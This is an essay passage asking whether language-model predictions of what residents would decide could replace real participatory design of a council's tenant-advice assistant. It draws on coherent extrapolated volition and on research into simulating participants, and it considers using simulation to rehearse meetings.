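Suppose all these faults disappeared. A town council wants an AI assistant to answer tenants' questions about repairs, rent and eviction. Thirty residents would have spent a winter deciding how the assistant should behave, including whether it should tell a tenant that she can take the council to court. Instead, the council runs a model that predicts exactly what they would have decided. The council then designs the assistant accordingly and tells everyone what it has done.

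This is like the case of the two towns, except that the results match because of knowledge rather than coincidence. The residents get an assistant that suits them as well as one they designed themselves would have, and their winter evenings stay free. They lose most of the benefits of designing together, though they could partly regain some.

| Benefit | What the residents have | What could bring some of it back |
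|---|---|---|
| Using abilities | Nothing from this project | Other work that takes judgement |
| Learning | Very little, unless they see the predicted arguments | Publishing the arguments and discussing them |
| Control | None, although the rules match what they would have chosen | A right to reject or change the rules |
| Recognition | The council cared what they would think, but nobody answered them | Officials who reply to objections and can change their minds |
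| Ties | None | Another shared activity, such as a choir |
| Attachment | None, since they made nothing | Revising the assistant after it is in use |

Unlike the residents whose council had secretly chosen a plan in October, they have no new skills or friends, but nobody has deceived them.

The residents' values affected the rules, but the council made the decision, and next year it can stop using the model. Someone might argue that the residents still had control, because if they had cared more about privacy, the model would have predicted different rules and the assistant would keep fewer records. But a sleeping baby's temperature also determines how many blankets its father puts on, and it is the father who decides.

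The prediction also reflects learning that the residents never did. A landlady might start the winter thinking that the assistant should never mention the courts. In January she would have heard a neighbour describe his eviction, and by March she would have voted the other way. The model predicts the March vote, but the real landlady never heard the neighbour's story, so she still holds her original opinion and thinks the assistant is giving tenants bad advice.

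Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", from the early 2000s, has a similar structure. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be, then act on that. Klingefjord and colleagues object that nobody could easily check the answer, and add that "it matters how we come up with the answer", because people should be able to endorse what AI systems do for them. If we assume a perfect prediction, checking isn't a problem, but endorsement still is. The council could publish the predicted arguments, and they might well persuade the landlady, just as most participants in the moral-graph study accepted where their values had ended up. She would then learn from the arguments but still wouldn't decide anything.

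It is also not obvious what the model should predict, because the residents' decision would have depended on who came, what they discussed first and whether the neighbour was ill that week in January. Suppose the council simulates the winter a thousand times, and the residents decide to mention the courts in 600 of them. Choosing the more common result may be sensible, but no resident agreed to that rule. If the council instead simulates one group with one agenda, it frames the question as the writer of a survey does, whereas real residents could have objected to the agenda.

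### What better models would not solve

Agnew and colleagues argue that, however accurate the models became, replacing participants with them would still conflict with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding. Perfect prediction would answer part of this objection. By representation, they mean making people's needs present in a process and responding when those needs change. A model that kept its predictions up to date would do much of that, probably more than a committee that met only once.

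Understanding is harder to assess. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien who wanders into a laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a two on a seven-point scale. The researcher can't treat this as a preference, because she has no idea what it would be like to be in the alien's place. The same worry applies if she studies a language model to learn about people. If the council somehow knew that the model's predictions were exact, it could use them without understanding the model. But it would still not understand its tenants very well, and that might matter when a distressed tenant came to the desk.

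The argument from inclusion holds up best. Agnew and colleagues use "inclusion" to mean sharing power, and they note that real participants can withhold information, refuse to continue or report wrongdoing. A tenant on the design group who discovered that the assistant was passing people's messages to the eviction team could ring a newspaper. If the tenant were simulated, the council might learn that a real one would have rung the newspaper, but nobody would have made the call and the council could keep quiet about it.

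Agnew and colleagues accept that some people may want to give up their part in the design process, and say that someone should ask them whether they do. The council could also use its model to predict the residents' answer, but asking them is simpler. If the model predicted that they would insist on deciding for themselves, the council would have to hold the meetings to follow the prediction.

The loss from simulating participants also depends on the size of the system. For an assistant used by 6,000 tenants, only a few can take part in a winter of meetings, but the others live nearby and may know someone who went. With a chatbot that millions use, the participants' enjoyment is such a small part of the total benefit that it gives the developer almost no reason to turn down an accurate prediction of what they would say. The better reason to turn it down is that users should not have to rely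 on the developer to decide what they would have wanted.

### Rehearsing a meeting

Simulation looks much better as preparation for a human process. *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (2024) suggests that officials could simulate a whole planning process before the real one begins, and Zhou and colleagues also propose this. A council could find out cheaply that its questionnaire confuses people or that its plan has nowhere to park a wheelchair. If the rehearsal let thirty residents skip the ten least interesting of their forty evenings, it would save them 750 hours.

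Simulation could also represent people who can't take part. Designers can't invite the families who will live in a block of flats that hasn't been built, and very ill people may not have the strength for a meeting. Other people already speak for them, usually by guessing, and even close relatives often guess wrong, so a simulation could be worth consulting even if it made many mistakes. A model playing Quin, the child who smashed the prototype, might have shown the researchers that the prototype was too unstable without upsetting a child. But the model would have had to represent Quin well, and the researchers learned much of what they knew about Quin by working with the child.

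*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly concludes that language models can complement but not replace human participants in behavioural research. Some newer planning research involves real people again. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of AI agents in participatory planning, people recruited online voted on changes to a virtual street modelled on one in Lausanne. The changes included more greenery, wider cycle lanes and much less parking.

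Rehearsing a meeting with a model can still distort the real one. An official who has seen the predicted plan may steer residents towards it, as the facilitator did for the council that had already chosen. Residents who see a list of simulated objections at the start may spend the evening discussing those instead of their own. The order that Chen and colleagues used would help, with the group writing down its own ideas before looking at the model's output.

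Agnew and colleagues also suggest letting people set the agenda and supervise their simulated substitutes. A bedridden man who can't attend a long series of evening meetings might be able to spend ten minutes reading what his substitute said. If he replaced a sentence with his own and the group had to respond to it, he would have taken part in the design process.
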